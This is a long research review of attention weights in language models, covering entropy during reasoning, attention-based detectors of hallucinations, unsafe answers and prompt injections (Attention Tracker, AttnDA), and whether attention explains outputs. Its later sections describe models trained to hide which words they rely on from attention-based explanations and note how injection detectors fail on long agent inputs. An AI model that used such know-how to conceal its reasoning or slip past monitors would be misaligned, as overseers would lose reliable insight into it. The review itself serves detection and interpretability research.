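When the researchers removed the heads that showed this pattern, with thinking off, an internal signal of refusal weakened more than when they removed random heads. This suggests that the heads support refusal, although the test measured the signal rather than the model's written answers. The test also doesn't show that the block's emptiness matters, because the heads may be retrieving information stored there. Yan and colleagues found that the model's internal states at the empty block distinguish requests it will refuse from those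 it will accept. Filling the block with neutral text of the same length would help show whether the heads depend on the block being empty or on the information stored there.

### When the context itself changes

Reasoning gives the final token more text to attend to, so its attention can spread out even if every head follows the same rule as before. For example, a head that divides its attention equally among all mentions of the answer has an entropy of 0 if the answer appears once, in a table, and 1.61 nats if the reasoning mentions it four more times.

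In the table study, Wang, Qin and colleagues added text without adding reasoning by writing the same tables in HTML instead of the more compact Markdown. Attention within the table became more diffuse, but the accuracy of direct answers changed by at most about two points in the five models they compared.

Tracking entropy throughout the reasoning has the same problem at every step. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) records raw attention entropy for each token of the reasoning on 500 problems, averages it over heads, and correlates it with accuracy at each step. The maximum possible entropy rises from 7.6 bits after 200 tokens to 11.0 bits after 2,000. If later steps are also less accurate because mistakes build up, entropy and accuracy will be correlated even if the spread of attention has no effect on accuracy. Comparing different answers at the same step would remove much of this problem.

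Entropy also varies a lot within a single piece of reasoning. Li and colleagues call tokens with concentrated attention "anchors" and those with diffuse attention "explorers". In one example, an explorer token spread its attention over several separate stages of the earlier reasoning. On average, the two groups still differed when the researchers used raw entropy, only the largest weights, or a fixed set of positions. Two answers could therefore differ in entropy just because the measured token is an anchor in one and an explorer in the other. Ending both answers with the same words, such as "The final answer is", would at least keep the measured token the same.

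Some entropy traces measure how evenly a head's output favours the possible answers, not how widely the head spreads its attention. In *Where CoT Reasoning Commits*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) track this for individual heads as a model reasons about multiple-choice questions. "Steadfast" heads consistently favour one option, while "wavering" heads do not. Training only 30 wavering heads achieved over 98% of the performance of training the whole model, and training steadfast heads helped much less. This doesn't tell us whether diffuse attention is useful, because a head can attend to a single token and still favour no answer.

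*Counting on Thinking* (2026) measures attention after reasoning more carefully. Its models play games in which they see a series of letters and then make a decision. The researchers use one part of the data to choose the heads that attend most to the letters, and measure those heads on another part. They calculate each head's normalized entropy before averaging, and report the attention mass on the letters separately. A further experiment could test whether the content of the reasoning affects the spread by replacing only the sentence that states the answer with a neutral one of the same length.

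## Can the final token's attention warn of a wrong answer or an injected instruction?

If a model's attention looks different when the model is about to go wrong, software could watch for the difference and raise an alarm with almost no extra computation. Researchers have tried this with false answers, unsafe answers and instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. Most report an AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Many scores are high, but the findings conflict on whether wrong answers come with spread-out or concentrated attention.

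### Diffuse attention and unsupported answers

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* tests whether attention entropy can identify hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or unsupported. Each model read a question and an answer, either true or false, that came from a dataset rather than from the model itself. The researcher measured the entropy of attention from the answer's last token, averaged over heads. The table gives the AUROC for the best of three layers (first, middle and last), treating high entropy as the sign of a false answer.

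| Dataset | Evidence passage? | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval-QA | Yes | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| FEVER (claims to check) | No | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | No | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Simple facts, such as capitals | No | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

On HaluEval-QA, the first layer gave the best signal in all three models. On the other datasets, a middle or last layer gave the best signal, but it was much weaker. The paper's explanation is that attention concentrates on the relevant part of the passage when the passage supports the answer.

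In the first layer, a token's query depends only on the token itself and its position, so a head can find copies of the answer's last word in the passage but can't check whether the passage supports the whole answer. A false answer that ends with a name from the passage could therefore look as well supported as a true one.

Answer length is another possible explanation, because the entropy is not adjusted for length and the paper reports no test of length alone, but the extra positions in longer answers probably don't explain the result by themselves. Suppose the passage and question have 100 tokens, the true answer has 4 and the false one has 15. The maximum entropy is then 0.10 nats higher for the false answer, whereas texts that range from 70 to 140 tokens differ in maximum entropy by up to 0.69 nats. An AUROC of 0.941 requires the mean entropies for true and false answers to be about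 2.2 standard deviations apart, if both groups follow a bell curve.

Length could still matter indirectly. If the true answers are mostly bare names and the false ones are full sentences, the last token is often part of a name in one group and a full stop in the other. That alone could change the entropy in the first layer a lot. Ending every answer with the same token would remove this difference. Giving the model an unrelated passage of the same length would test whether the evidence matters.

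### Concentrated attention and wrong answers

*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) reports the opposite result. Three models wrote their own answers to four sets of questions. For every token of an answer, van Dijk measured how far each head's attention was from uniform, using the divergence $\log n - H$, and averaged this over the answer. Van Dijk then trained a logistic regression to predict from these averages whether the answer was correct.

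The AUROC was 0.89 to 0.91 on TruthfulQA, 0.84 to 0.85 on the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA, and 0.78 to 0.80 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. On GSM8K it was 0.95 for Qwen3-4B but only 0.77 and 0.79 for the other two models. These scores don't show the direction of the difference, because the regression can give each head a positive or a negative weight.

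The direction comes from a separate comparison of the highest divergences within each answer. Van Dijk found that these were higher in wrong answers, with the widest gap at the 99th percentile. Wrong answers therefore had more extreme cases of concentrated attention, but their typical attention may have differed little from that of correct answers.

Two of the paper's other conclusions are weaker than they sound. The first is that the signal is concentrated in the middle layers. But removing these layers in the test on TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B lowered the AUROC only from 0.858 to 0.844. The second is that the signal is concentrated on factual words, because 73% of the most extreme 1% of words were named entities. But 67% of all the words in that analysis (961 of 1,445) were named entities. The top 1% is about 15 words, so it contained about 11 named entities, and we would expect 10 by chance.

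Some of the signal was present before the model wrote anything. A regression that used only attention within the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.87 for attention from the answer. The prompt-only regression might help flag difficult questions early, although it averages over all the prompt's tokens rather than using only the last.

### Do the two results conflict?

The experiments differ in almost every way that could affect the direction.

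| | *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* | van Dijk |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the answers | The datasets' creators | The model itself |
| Attention measured from | The last answer token | Every answer token |
| Layers | First, middle and last | All |
| Combining heads | Simple average | Trained regression |
| Measure | Raw entropy | Divergence from uniform |
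| Adjustment for length | None | None |

The last two rows matter most. For a fixed number of positions, higher divergence always means lower entropy, but both can rise when the text gets longer. This happens, for example, when a head puts half its weight on one token and spreads the other half evenly over the rest.

| Measure | 50 positions | 100 positions | Attention seems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 2.64 | 2.99 | More diffuse |
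| Divergence from uniform | 1.27 | 1.61 | More concentrated |
| Normalized entropy | 0.67 | 0.65 | More concentrated |

The head follows the same rule in both texts. So if wrong answers tend to be longer, one researcher could report that their attention is more diffuse and another that it is more concentrated, and both could be describing the effect of length.

Longer answers were more often wrong in van Dijk's data. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.36 for predicting a correct answer on TriviaQA, or 0.64 if shorter answers are scored as more likely to be correct. The paper describes such results as close to chance or weakly reversed, but the divergence includes a $\log n$ term. With a 30-token prompt, the last token of a 5-token answer can attend to 35 positions, and the last token of a 30-token answer can attend to 60. If a head's entropy is the same in both cases, its divergence is 0.54 nats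 higher for the longer answer.

Length alone can't explain the regression's AUROC of 0.84 on the same questions, but it could explain some of the difference in direction. The two results don't clearly conflict, and neither supports a general rule that diffuse or concentrated attention means a wrong answer. Comparing normalized and raw entropy for right and wrong answers of the same length would be a much better test.

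### A detector built on each head's entropy

Before looking at any answers, Ostmeier and colleagues predicted that heads whose attention is still easy to change would spread it more widely, and that answers relying on such heads would be wrong more often. Their detector, HeadEntropy, calculates $1 - \sum_j a_j^2$ for each head at each token, averages over the tokens in a section such as the answer, and then averages over all heads. A higher value means the answer is more likely to be wrong.

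They first tested the idea behind it on five saved stages in the training of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. On questions whose answers the model learned between two stages, attention became more concentrated than on other questions. The effect was consistent but tiny, about 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Without any training, HeadEntropy had an average AUROC of 0.736 across five models and five datasets, compared with 0.646 for the model's uncertainty about each next token.

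| Dataset | HeadEntropy | Next-token uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| MedMCQA (medical multiple choice) | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| HotpotQA | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| FEVER | 0.63 | 0.58 |

A regression that learned a weight for each head raised the average score to 0.867 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. When they came from different datasets, it did no better than an unweighted average across heads. The learned weights therefore mostly reflected the training dataset, while the unweighted average carried over to the new one.

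Answer length is also a concern. The researchers let the models write up to 768 tokens and excluded answers that hit this limit from the training data only. An answer cut off mid-reasoning is usually marked wrong, and its later tokens have more text to attend to. These answers would therefore create a link between diffuse attention and wrong answers even if the attention had nothing to do with the error.

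The results fit this explanation. The signal was strongest in models that reason before answering, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.82, and weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, which answers directly. It was also strong on MedMCQA, where the reasoning averaged 368 to 519 tokens, compared with 154 to 310 on TriviaQA. Ostmeier and colleagues compared HeadEntropy with nine other methods, none of which used output length alone. They leave open why the signal was weaker in Llama.

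### Attention to the preceding token

A detector can also track where attention goes instead of how widely it spreads. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) noticed that some heads usually attend strongly to the preceding token but do so less when the model makes something up. When they asked Llama-3.1 8B what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait, it wrongly mentioned a falcon, and one head's attention to the preceding token dropped sharply at "falcon".

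Averaging over all the heads in a layer hid most of this difference, so their method, RAUQ, picks one head in each layer. It takes the head with the highest average attention to the preceding token in the answer being checked, which requires no labelled examples. It then calculates a confidence $c_i$ for each token from the token's probability $p_i$, the head's attention to the preceding token $a_i$, and the confidence in that token:

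$$c_i = \alpha p_i + (1-\alpha)\, a_i\, c_{i-1}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2, the new token has a probability of 0.6 and the previous token's confidence was 0.8. With an attention weight of 0.7, the new confidence is 0.57. If the weight drops to 0.1, the confidence is 0.18, although the token's probability is still 0.6. Low confidence in one token also lowers the confidence of later tokens. For each layer, the method averages the negative logarithm of the confidence over the answer, then takes the highest average from the middle third of the layers.

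Vazhentsev and colleagues evaluate this with the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the most uncertain ones are removed. A score of 0 means the method does no better than removing answers at random. RAUQ averaged 0.413 for Llama-3.1 8B across 12 datasets of questions, summaries and translations.

An earlier score that uses only attention weights did much worse, averaging 0.069. Leaving out the prompt's tokens raised this to 0.101, and choosing one head per layer raised it to 0.144. Most of RAUQ's advantage over this score therefore came from adding token probabilities and carrying the confidence forward. Still, removing attention from the formula often made the results substantially worse. For models trained to follow instructions, RAUQ uses an $\alpha$ of 0.9, so the score depends mostly on how certain the model is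 of each token.

The drop in attention to the preceding token doesn't show whether attention has become more diffuse, because the weight may have moved to another token. RAUQ therefore doesn't settle the disagreement about spread. It also doesn't use attention from the final prompt token, because it computes confidence in the answer's first token from that token's probability alone.

### Safe and unsafe answers

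*The Side Effects of Being Smart* looks for a similar warning sign in unsafe answers. Each of its 2,676 prompts spreads a harmful request over several images, so a model has to work out how the images are related to understand the request. The researchers compared the attention entropy of safe and unsafe answers in four models, at each layer and at different points in the answer.

With several images, unsafe answers had lower entropy on average than safe ones. In the two models that reason before answering, the difference appeared mainly early in the response. With a single image, the researchers found no clear pattern. Safe and unsafe answers had similar average lengths, so length is less likely to explain the difference here than in the other studies. The researchers suggest that the models may prioritize solving the puzzle over safety, much as people drop secondary goals when a task is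 demanding.

However, in each of the four models, less than 4% of the safe answers were proper refusals, meaning that the model recognized the harm and refused for that reason. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, only 0.7% were proper refusals, while 72% were harmless but unhelpful and 23% misunderstood the request. The comparison is therefore mostly between specific answers and vague or mistaken ones. Lower entropy could mean that the model had found the relevant details in the images, whether or not it had neglected safety.

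The answers also came from different prompts, so some kinds of puzzle may produce both lower entropy and more unsafe answers. The researchers call their evidence correlational. They report average differences but not how well entropy identifies individual unsafe answers, so we don't know whether it could warn of them.

### Why attention entropy isn't the model's uncertainty

Attention entropy measures how spread out a head's attention is, while predictive entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. Diffuse attention therefore does not necessarily mean that the model is unsure what to write, and such uncertainty may not explain all these detectors.

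A head's attention can easily be concentrated when the model is uncertain about the next token, or spread out when the model is nearly certain. For example, a head might put all its weight on a sentence saying that a meeting is on either Monday or Tuesday, and the model could still give both days similar probabilities. Another head might spread its weight over twenty mentions of Paris, and the model could be almost certain to write "Paris".

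Li and colleagues found a weak correlation (−0.19) between how spread out attention was and how uncertain the model was, so either one accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the other. Attention was slightly more concentrated where the model was less certain, the opposite of the pattern expected if spread-out attention signalled uncertainty. The researchers also split the tokens, which came from mathematical reasoning, at the median of each measure and looked for typical examples.

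| | Concentrated attention | Diffuse attention |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable token | "number", "equation", "because" | "divide", "minus", "possible" |
| Unpredictable token | "Wait", "Maybe", "First" | Parts of formulas, such as "sqrt" and "theta" |

The next word can be hard to predict even when the model's attention is on just a few earlier tokens, as with "Wait" at a point where the model could continue in many ways. The next word may also be obvious when attention is spread over several earlier steps, as with "minus" in a calculation.

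A training experiment also indicates that high predictive entropy and diffuse attention pick out different tokens. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on only a fifth of the tokens in each answer. Training on the tokens with the highest predictive entropy gave an average score of 34.4 on four mathematics tests, about the same as training on every token. Training on those with the most diffuse attention gave 22.1, and five of the eight runs collapsed.

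These results come from one layer, with the weights averaged over heads before the entropy calculation, so a particular head could track uncertainty more closely. Even a good measure of uncertainty can miss errors, because a model may give a popular mistake high confidence. When Vazhentsev and colleagues examined wrong answers that RAUQ had rated as confident, most were common misconceptions.

### How Attention Tracker looks for injected instructions

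In a prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction into text that a model reads as part of its work, such as an email or a web page, and the model may follow it instead of the user's instruction. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) found that when this happens, certain heads attend less from the final prompt token to the original instruction, which the paper calls the distraction effect.

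Their method first selects the heads that show the effect most reliably. The researchers used a simple instruction to say a random word, followed by one of 30 sentences written by GPT-4. They made a second version of each prompt by adding a basic injected instruction to say something else. For each head, they measured the final token's attention mass on the original instruction in both versions. They kept the head if

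$$\mu_{\text{clean}} - k\sigma_{\text{clean}} > \mu_{\text{injected}} + k\sigma_{\text{injected}}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean attention mass, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, and $k$ is 4. For example, suppose a head's mass averages 0.60 on clean prompts and 0.20 on injected ones, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04. The left side is 0.48 and the right side is 0.36, so the method keeps the head. If both standard deviations were 0.06, the two sides would be 0.36 and 0.44, and the method would reject it.

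To check a new prompt, the method computes a focus score, which is the average attention mass that the selected heads place on the instruction. If the score falls below a chosen threshold, the method flags the prompt as injected. The check needs no extra run because the model has to process the prompt anyway.

Hung and colleagues tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The AUROC was 0.99 or 1.00 on one collection of injections and 0.97 to 0.99 on another, called deepset. It depended heavily on which heads were used. In Llama-3-8B, the rule kept about 0.3% of the heads, roughly three out of 1,024, and reached 0.986 on deepset. Using every head gave 0.821, and a stricter rule that kept about one head gave 0.869.

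An injection also makes the prompt longer, which can reduce attention to the original instruction regardless of the injection's content. The researchers varied the length of the data and found that the focus score fell only slightly. This suggests that length matters little within the range they tested, but the heads were still selected by comparing sentences with longer versions of the same sentences. Adding a harmless sentence of equal length to the clean prompts would show how much of the drop in attention comes from the injected instruction.

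### The same detector in an agent

Software agents read much longer and messier text than these tests contain. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested Attention Tracker on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as banking and sending messages. They treated the user's request as the instruction and the agent's tool output as the data, and measured attention at the step where the agent reads the injected text.

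Kawasaki and Lee also report that the original paper and its published code compute the focus score differently. The paper defines it as the attention mass on the instruction, while the code divides this by the mass on the instruction and the data together. If a head gives 70% of its attention to the first token, 20% to the instruction and 10% to the data, the first version gives 0.20 and the second gives 0.67. They used the second version, which stays the same when attention to the first token changes, as long as the ratio between instruction and data doesn't. They also corrected an error that had misplaced the boundaries between instruction and data in some models.

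The table gives the average AUROC over the same five models. The first column of results uses heads selected on the original made-up sentences, and the second uses heads selected on other examples from the same dataset. The last column shows AttnDA, Kawasaki and Lee's replacement, which they also trained on the same dataset.

| Dataset | Original heads | Reselected heads | AttnDA |
|---|---|---|---|
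| deepset (short prompts) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool outputs) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (agent tasks) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

They reproduced the strong result on short prompts, but on AgentDojo the detector did little better than guessing. Scores also varied widely across the five models, from 0.39 for Qwen2 1.5B to 0.83 for Gemma 2 9B. On InjecAgent, reselecting the heads solved most of the problem, so the original heads hadn't worked well there. The InjecAgent scores are uncertain, though, because it has only 16 clean examples against 992 attacks. On AgentDojo, even the reselected heads did poorly.

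A different threshold wouldn't have helped much, because AUROC takes every threshold into account. In Llama-3-8B, the focus scores of clean and injected AgentDojo prompts largely overlapped, probably partly because the prompts varied in length. Under uniform attention, a 20-token request gets a focus score of 0.25 with a 60-token tool output and 0.01 with a 2,000-token one. Adding 50 tokens of injected text would lower the first score to 0.15 but hardly change the second. A threshold that works for short prompts could therefore flag almost every long one, and ordinary differences in length could hide the effect of an injection.

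AttnDA worked much better because it can use heads that Attention Tracker discards. It gives every head a weight, which is roughly

$$w = \frac{\mu_{\text{injected}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{injected}} + \sigma^2_{\text{clean}}}$$

and adds up the weighted focus scores. The weight is negative for a head that attends less to the instruction when there is an injection, and positive for one that attends more. Attention Tracker keeps only heads of the first kind.

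In Qwen2 1.5B, nearly all heads had negative weights on deepset and LLMail-Inject, but 41.7% had positive weights on AgentDojo, so the distraction effect partly reversed. The AgentDojo weights also had cosine similarities of only 0.06 to 0.17 with those from other datasets, where 1 would mean the same pattern. Weights from different resamples of the AgentDojo data had an average similarity of 0.80 with each other, so noise alone doesn't explain the mismatch.

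Attention contained useful information about injections in the agent tasks, but a detector had to learn it from similar examples. When Kawasaki and Lee trained AttnDA on one of the other three datasets, its AUROC on AgentDojo was only 0.62 to 0.65. Classifiers that used the final token's residual stream did worse in the same test, at 0.54 to 0.59, although one trained on AgentDojo itself reached 0.91.

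The AgentDojo results come from only 51 examples. If half of them were attacks, a detector that guessed would typically score about 0.08 above or below 0.5, so most of the differences between models mean little. The gap between 0.62 and 0.94 is harder to attribute to chance, since the 95% interval for AttnDA runs from 0.84 to 1.00. Kawasaki and Lee used so few examples because storing the full table of attention weights took too much memory. Both detectors need only the final token's row, so computing that row alone would allow a larger test.

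## Do attention weights explain the output?

A detector only needs attention to differ between good and bad cases, but an explanation has to do more. Suppose a model answers "Canberra", and one head gives 60% of its attention from the final token to "Australia". We might make three claims about this. The first, about routing, is that the head gave that position 60% of the weight in its average. The second, about plausibility, is that attending to "Australia" makes sense as a way to find the answer. The third, about causes, is that the model answered "Canberra" because it read from that position.

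The routing claim is true by definition, although it leaves out the size and direction of the value vector. The plausibility claim depends on what people find convincing. The causal claim is about what would happen if the model couldn't use that position, so the weights alone can't establish it. Much of the dispute over attention has been about when, if ever, routing is good evidence for the causal claim.

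### The dispute of 2019

When Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation* in 2019, researchers often explained a prediction by highlighting the words with the most attention. The paper tested this practice, mostly on small classifiers. In these classifiers, a recurrent network processed the text in both directions and produced a vector for each word. A single attention layer then averaged these vectors, and the model made its prediction from the average.

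"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with gradients, which estimate how much the output would change if a word's input changed slightly. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, averaged between 0.08 and 0.47 on the classification tasks. It averaged 0.65 to 0.81 with a simpler network that didn't mix information between words. Mixing probably explains the difference, because the weight on a position is then no longer a weight on one word.

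Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and kept everything else fixed. One model put much of its attention on "waste" in a film review and gave the review a score of 0.01, meaning it was almost certainly negative. They found other weights that emphasized "was" and produced the same score. Shuffling the original weights at random typically changed the score by only 0.006.

For each text, Jain and Wallace searched for the attention weights that differed most from the model's original weights while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights that don't overlap. Many of the alternatives came close to 0.69. An exception was medical records that the model had classified as showing diabetes, probably because a few words clearly indicated the diagnosis.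 Jain and Wallace argued that if attention can fall on either "waste" or "was" without changing the prediction, it is misleading to present either word as the reason for that prediction.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set one attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. In models that attended to whole sentences, zeroing the largest weight changed only about 9% to 14% of decisions, although the texts averaged 4 to 16 sentences. Attention still carried some information. On questions from Yahoo Answers, zeroing the largest weight changed about 9% of decisions, compared with about 2% for a random weight.

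Redundancy could explain many of the unchanged decisions. If three sentences all show that a question is about sport, removing one won't change the decision, even if the model uses all three. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes the same problem for parts of a model that do the same job.

Serrano and Smith's other test is less vulnerable to this objection. They removed items in order of attention until the decision changed, then did the same in order of gradient. In every model that mixed information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients, or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

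### Could a trained model produce the alternatives?

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had found their alternative weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

They first checked whether the classifiers needed learned attention by training versions with uniform weights. On two news datasets, the score fell by less than 0.01, so they set these datasets aside because changing the weights could hardly have mattered. For the other four, they trained new models to copy the original models' predictions while using attention weights as different as possible from theirs. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 1. The last column is the divergence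 between the new model's attention and the original's.

| Task | Original attention | Uniform attention | Trained to differ | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| Short film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 |
| Long film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 |

Trained models can therefore reach the same accuracy with very different attention, which supports part of Jain and Wallace's argument. But for a given change in the output, the models' attention usually couldn't differ as much as it did when the search was run separately for each text.

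Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the attention weights to a simpler network that saw each word without its context. On long film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. They took this as evidence that the original attention reflects something meaningful about the words. That seems right, but the result shows which words are useful for the task, and the original model may have used others. The comparison is also uneven for diabetes, because the model trained to attend differently had itself dropped to 0.690, so its weights might be expected to work poorly in the simpler network.

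They conclude that the answer depends on what we want from an explanation. A faithful explanation reflects how the model reached its output, while a plausible one only has to make sense to people. Multiple sets of weights for the same prediction are a problem only for someone who wants the one true account of it.

### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed how someone could exploit this gap. They chose words that a model needed for a task and added a penalty for attending to them during training:

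$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log(1 - m)$$

Here $m$ is the attention mass on the chosen words and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is near zero when $m$ is small and grows without limit as $m$ approaches 1. In one task, the model had to tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies, in data where gender was a strong clue. The chosen words revealed gender, such as "Ms." and "he". In another task, the model had to judge a film review that had an irrelevant sentence attached, and the chosen words were all the words in the review.

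The researchers tested recurrent classifiers and BERT, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads. The arrows show the change from ordinary training to training with the penalty, and the last column gives the accuracy of models trained without the chosen words. BERT's attention values are averages over heads.

| Model and task | Attention on chosen words | Accuracy | Accuracy without the words |
|---|---|---|---|
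| Recurrent, occupation | 50.3% → 0.08% | 96.4% → 96.4% | 93.3% |
| BERT, occupation | 13.9% → 0.01% | 97.2% → 97.2% | 95.0% |
| BERT, gender | 80.8% → under 0.001% | 100% → 99.9% | 72.8% |
| BERT, film review | 59.0% → under 0.01% | 90.8% → 90.9% | 50.4% |
| Recurrent, film review | 77.7% → 0.04% | 76.9% → 60.6% | 49.1% |

In the first four rows, attention to the chosen words almost vanished, but accuracy stayed well above what the models could reach without those words, so the models must still have been using them. The recurrent model failed to reduce its attention to the film review without losing accuracy, perhaps because it was too small to do both.

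Pruthi and colleagues found that their models got around the penalty on attention to pronouns in two ways. In the recurrent model trained to identify gender, information about a pronoun moved to neighbouring positions before the attention layer. When the researchers set the pronouns' attention weights to exactly zero, the model still got over 99% of cases right. A simpler model couldn't move information between words. Instead, its vectors for the pronouns became much longer during training, which compensated for their tiny weights. Its accuracy fell to about 50% when the researchers set those weights to zero.

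They also showed three graduate students 50 highlighted biographies from each version of the recurrent occupation model. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the original model's predictions but none of those from the model trained with the penalty. Three people is a small sample, but the result fits the table.

This is a strong argument against treating low attention as proof that a model ignores something, particularly if its developer has a reason to hide that the model uses it. It is weaker evidence about ordinary models. Before the penalty, words indicating gender made up about 6.5% of the biographies but received 50.3% of the recurrent model's attention, which correctly suggested that gender mattered.

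### Why a head's output doesn't determine its weights

Different weights can give the same result even inside a single head. Suppose a head attends to $n$ positions, and each value vector has $d$ entries. If we add a small number $\delta_j$ to each weight, the head's output stays the same when

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \delta_j v_j = 0$$

This is $d$ equations, one for each entry. The weights must also still sum to 1, which adds one more:

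$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \delta_j = 0$$

An attention head reading $n$ tokens has $n$ weights. If its value vectors have $d$ entries, the head's output gives $d$ equations for these weights, and the requirement that they sum to 1 gives one more. At most $d + 1$ of these equations are independent, so there are at least $n - d - 1$ independent ways to change the weights without changing the output. With 1,000 tokens and value vectors of 128 entries, that is at least 871. Softmax makes every weight positive, and small enough changes of this kind keep them positive. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) give this argument in *On Identifiability in Transformers* and conclude that attention weights on long texts are "not identifiable", meaning that we can't recover them from the head's output.

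The same output can come from very diffuse or very concentrated attention. For example, three tokens might have the single-number values 1, 2 and 3. If each token gets a third of the attention, the output is 2. If the weights are 0.005, 0.99 and 0.005, the output is still 2, but the entropy of the weights falls from 1.10 nats to 0.06.

The count of 871 doesn't show how far the weights can move. Brunner and colleagues note that the weights can move only slightly in any direction that lowers a weight already close to zero. In the example, if nearly all the attention is on the token with value 1, the output is close to 1, and no very different set of weights can produce the same output. When $n$ is 129 or less, the argument doesn't guarantee that the weights can move at all.

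More importantly, the argument doesn't show that the trained model could have used the other weights. For a given prompt, the queries and keys fully determine the weights. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that the earlier proof ignored this. They took a sample of film reviews, each 66 to 128 tokens long, and built 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each review. None of these sets could have come from the head they studied, because its queries and keys had only 64 entries each. They still conclude that the weights may not be unique.

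Suppose the keys and values stay fixed and only the final token's query can change. If the query has 128 entries, there are 128 unknowns, and keeping the output fixed imposes 128 equations. In general, no small change to the query can then change the weights without also changing the output. The 871 free directions are therefore mostly unavailable unless the keys or values change too.

Part of a head's attention weights can have no effect on its output, which matters when someone tries to infer from the output why the head attended as it did. Brunner and colleagues suggest removing this part, which leaves what they call effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, this removed a large peak of attention on a separator token. But effective weights can be negative, so we can't calculate their Shannon entropy. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version that is unique and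 still forms a probability distribution.

### Many ways to match brackets

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, used sequences of nested brackets to study whether ordinary training can produce very different attention for the same task, without anyone trying to make it differ. The model must know which bracket to close next. After "{ [ ]", for example, only "}" can close a bracket. An obvious method is to attend to the most recent bracket still open, so a researcher might look for that pattern.

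The researchers proved that a two-layer transformer can also solve the task with uniform attention. The model can give "(" and ")" opposite effects, so the contributions of each matched pair cancel. In the example, only "{" and a marker at the start still contribute, and the network after the attention layer can use the "{" to choose "}". When the researchers forced models to use uniform attention, the models reached over 99% accuracy.

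The researchers also trained models from 40 random starting points without fixing the attention. All the models in these experiments reached at least 97% accuracy on sequences like those in training, but most didn't show the obvious pattern. On one test sequence, the squared differences between two models' attention weights added up to about 2.2 on average, compared with 2.85 for random weights. When the researchers restricted what the first layer could compute, the figure fell to 0.24, so training doesn't always produce such varied attention.

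Ordinary training produced these alternatives, which answers part of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection. The alternatives undermine attempts to infer a model's method from its pattern of attention weights. But they don't show that attention is irrelevant within any one model, because each model may depend on its own pattern. How fully matched brackets cancelled helped predict accuracy on much longer sequences, but cancellation depends on the value vectors as well as the weights.

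### Are other methods more reliable?

Much of the case against attention came from comparing it with other ways of scoring words, so the reliability of those methods matters too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), tested six such methods on modern language models. They hid a sentence giving a password, "Yin", in a long irrelevant text and asked for the password at the end. After checking that the model answered correctly, they used each method to score how much every prompt token influenced the answer "Yin". They counted the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question as relevant, and everything else as a distractor.

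The table gives the results for Mistral-7B. The "share" is the percentage of the total score that went to relevant tokens. The "ratio", calculated from the share, is the average relevant token's score divided by the average distractor's.

| Method | Share, 1,000 tokens | Share, 10,000 tokens | Ratio, 1,000 tokens | Ratio, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.2% | 0.7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
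| Size of gradient | 10.2% | 1.2% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Input times gradient | 13.6% | 1.8% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5% | 3.7% | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| TDD | 13.3% | 4.4% | 2.0 | 6.3 |
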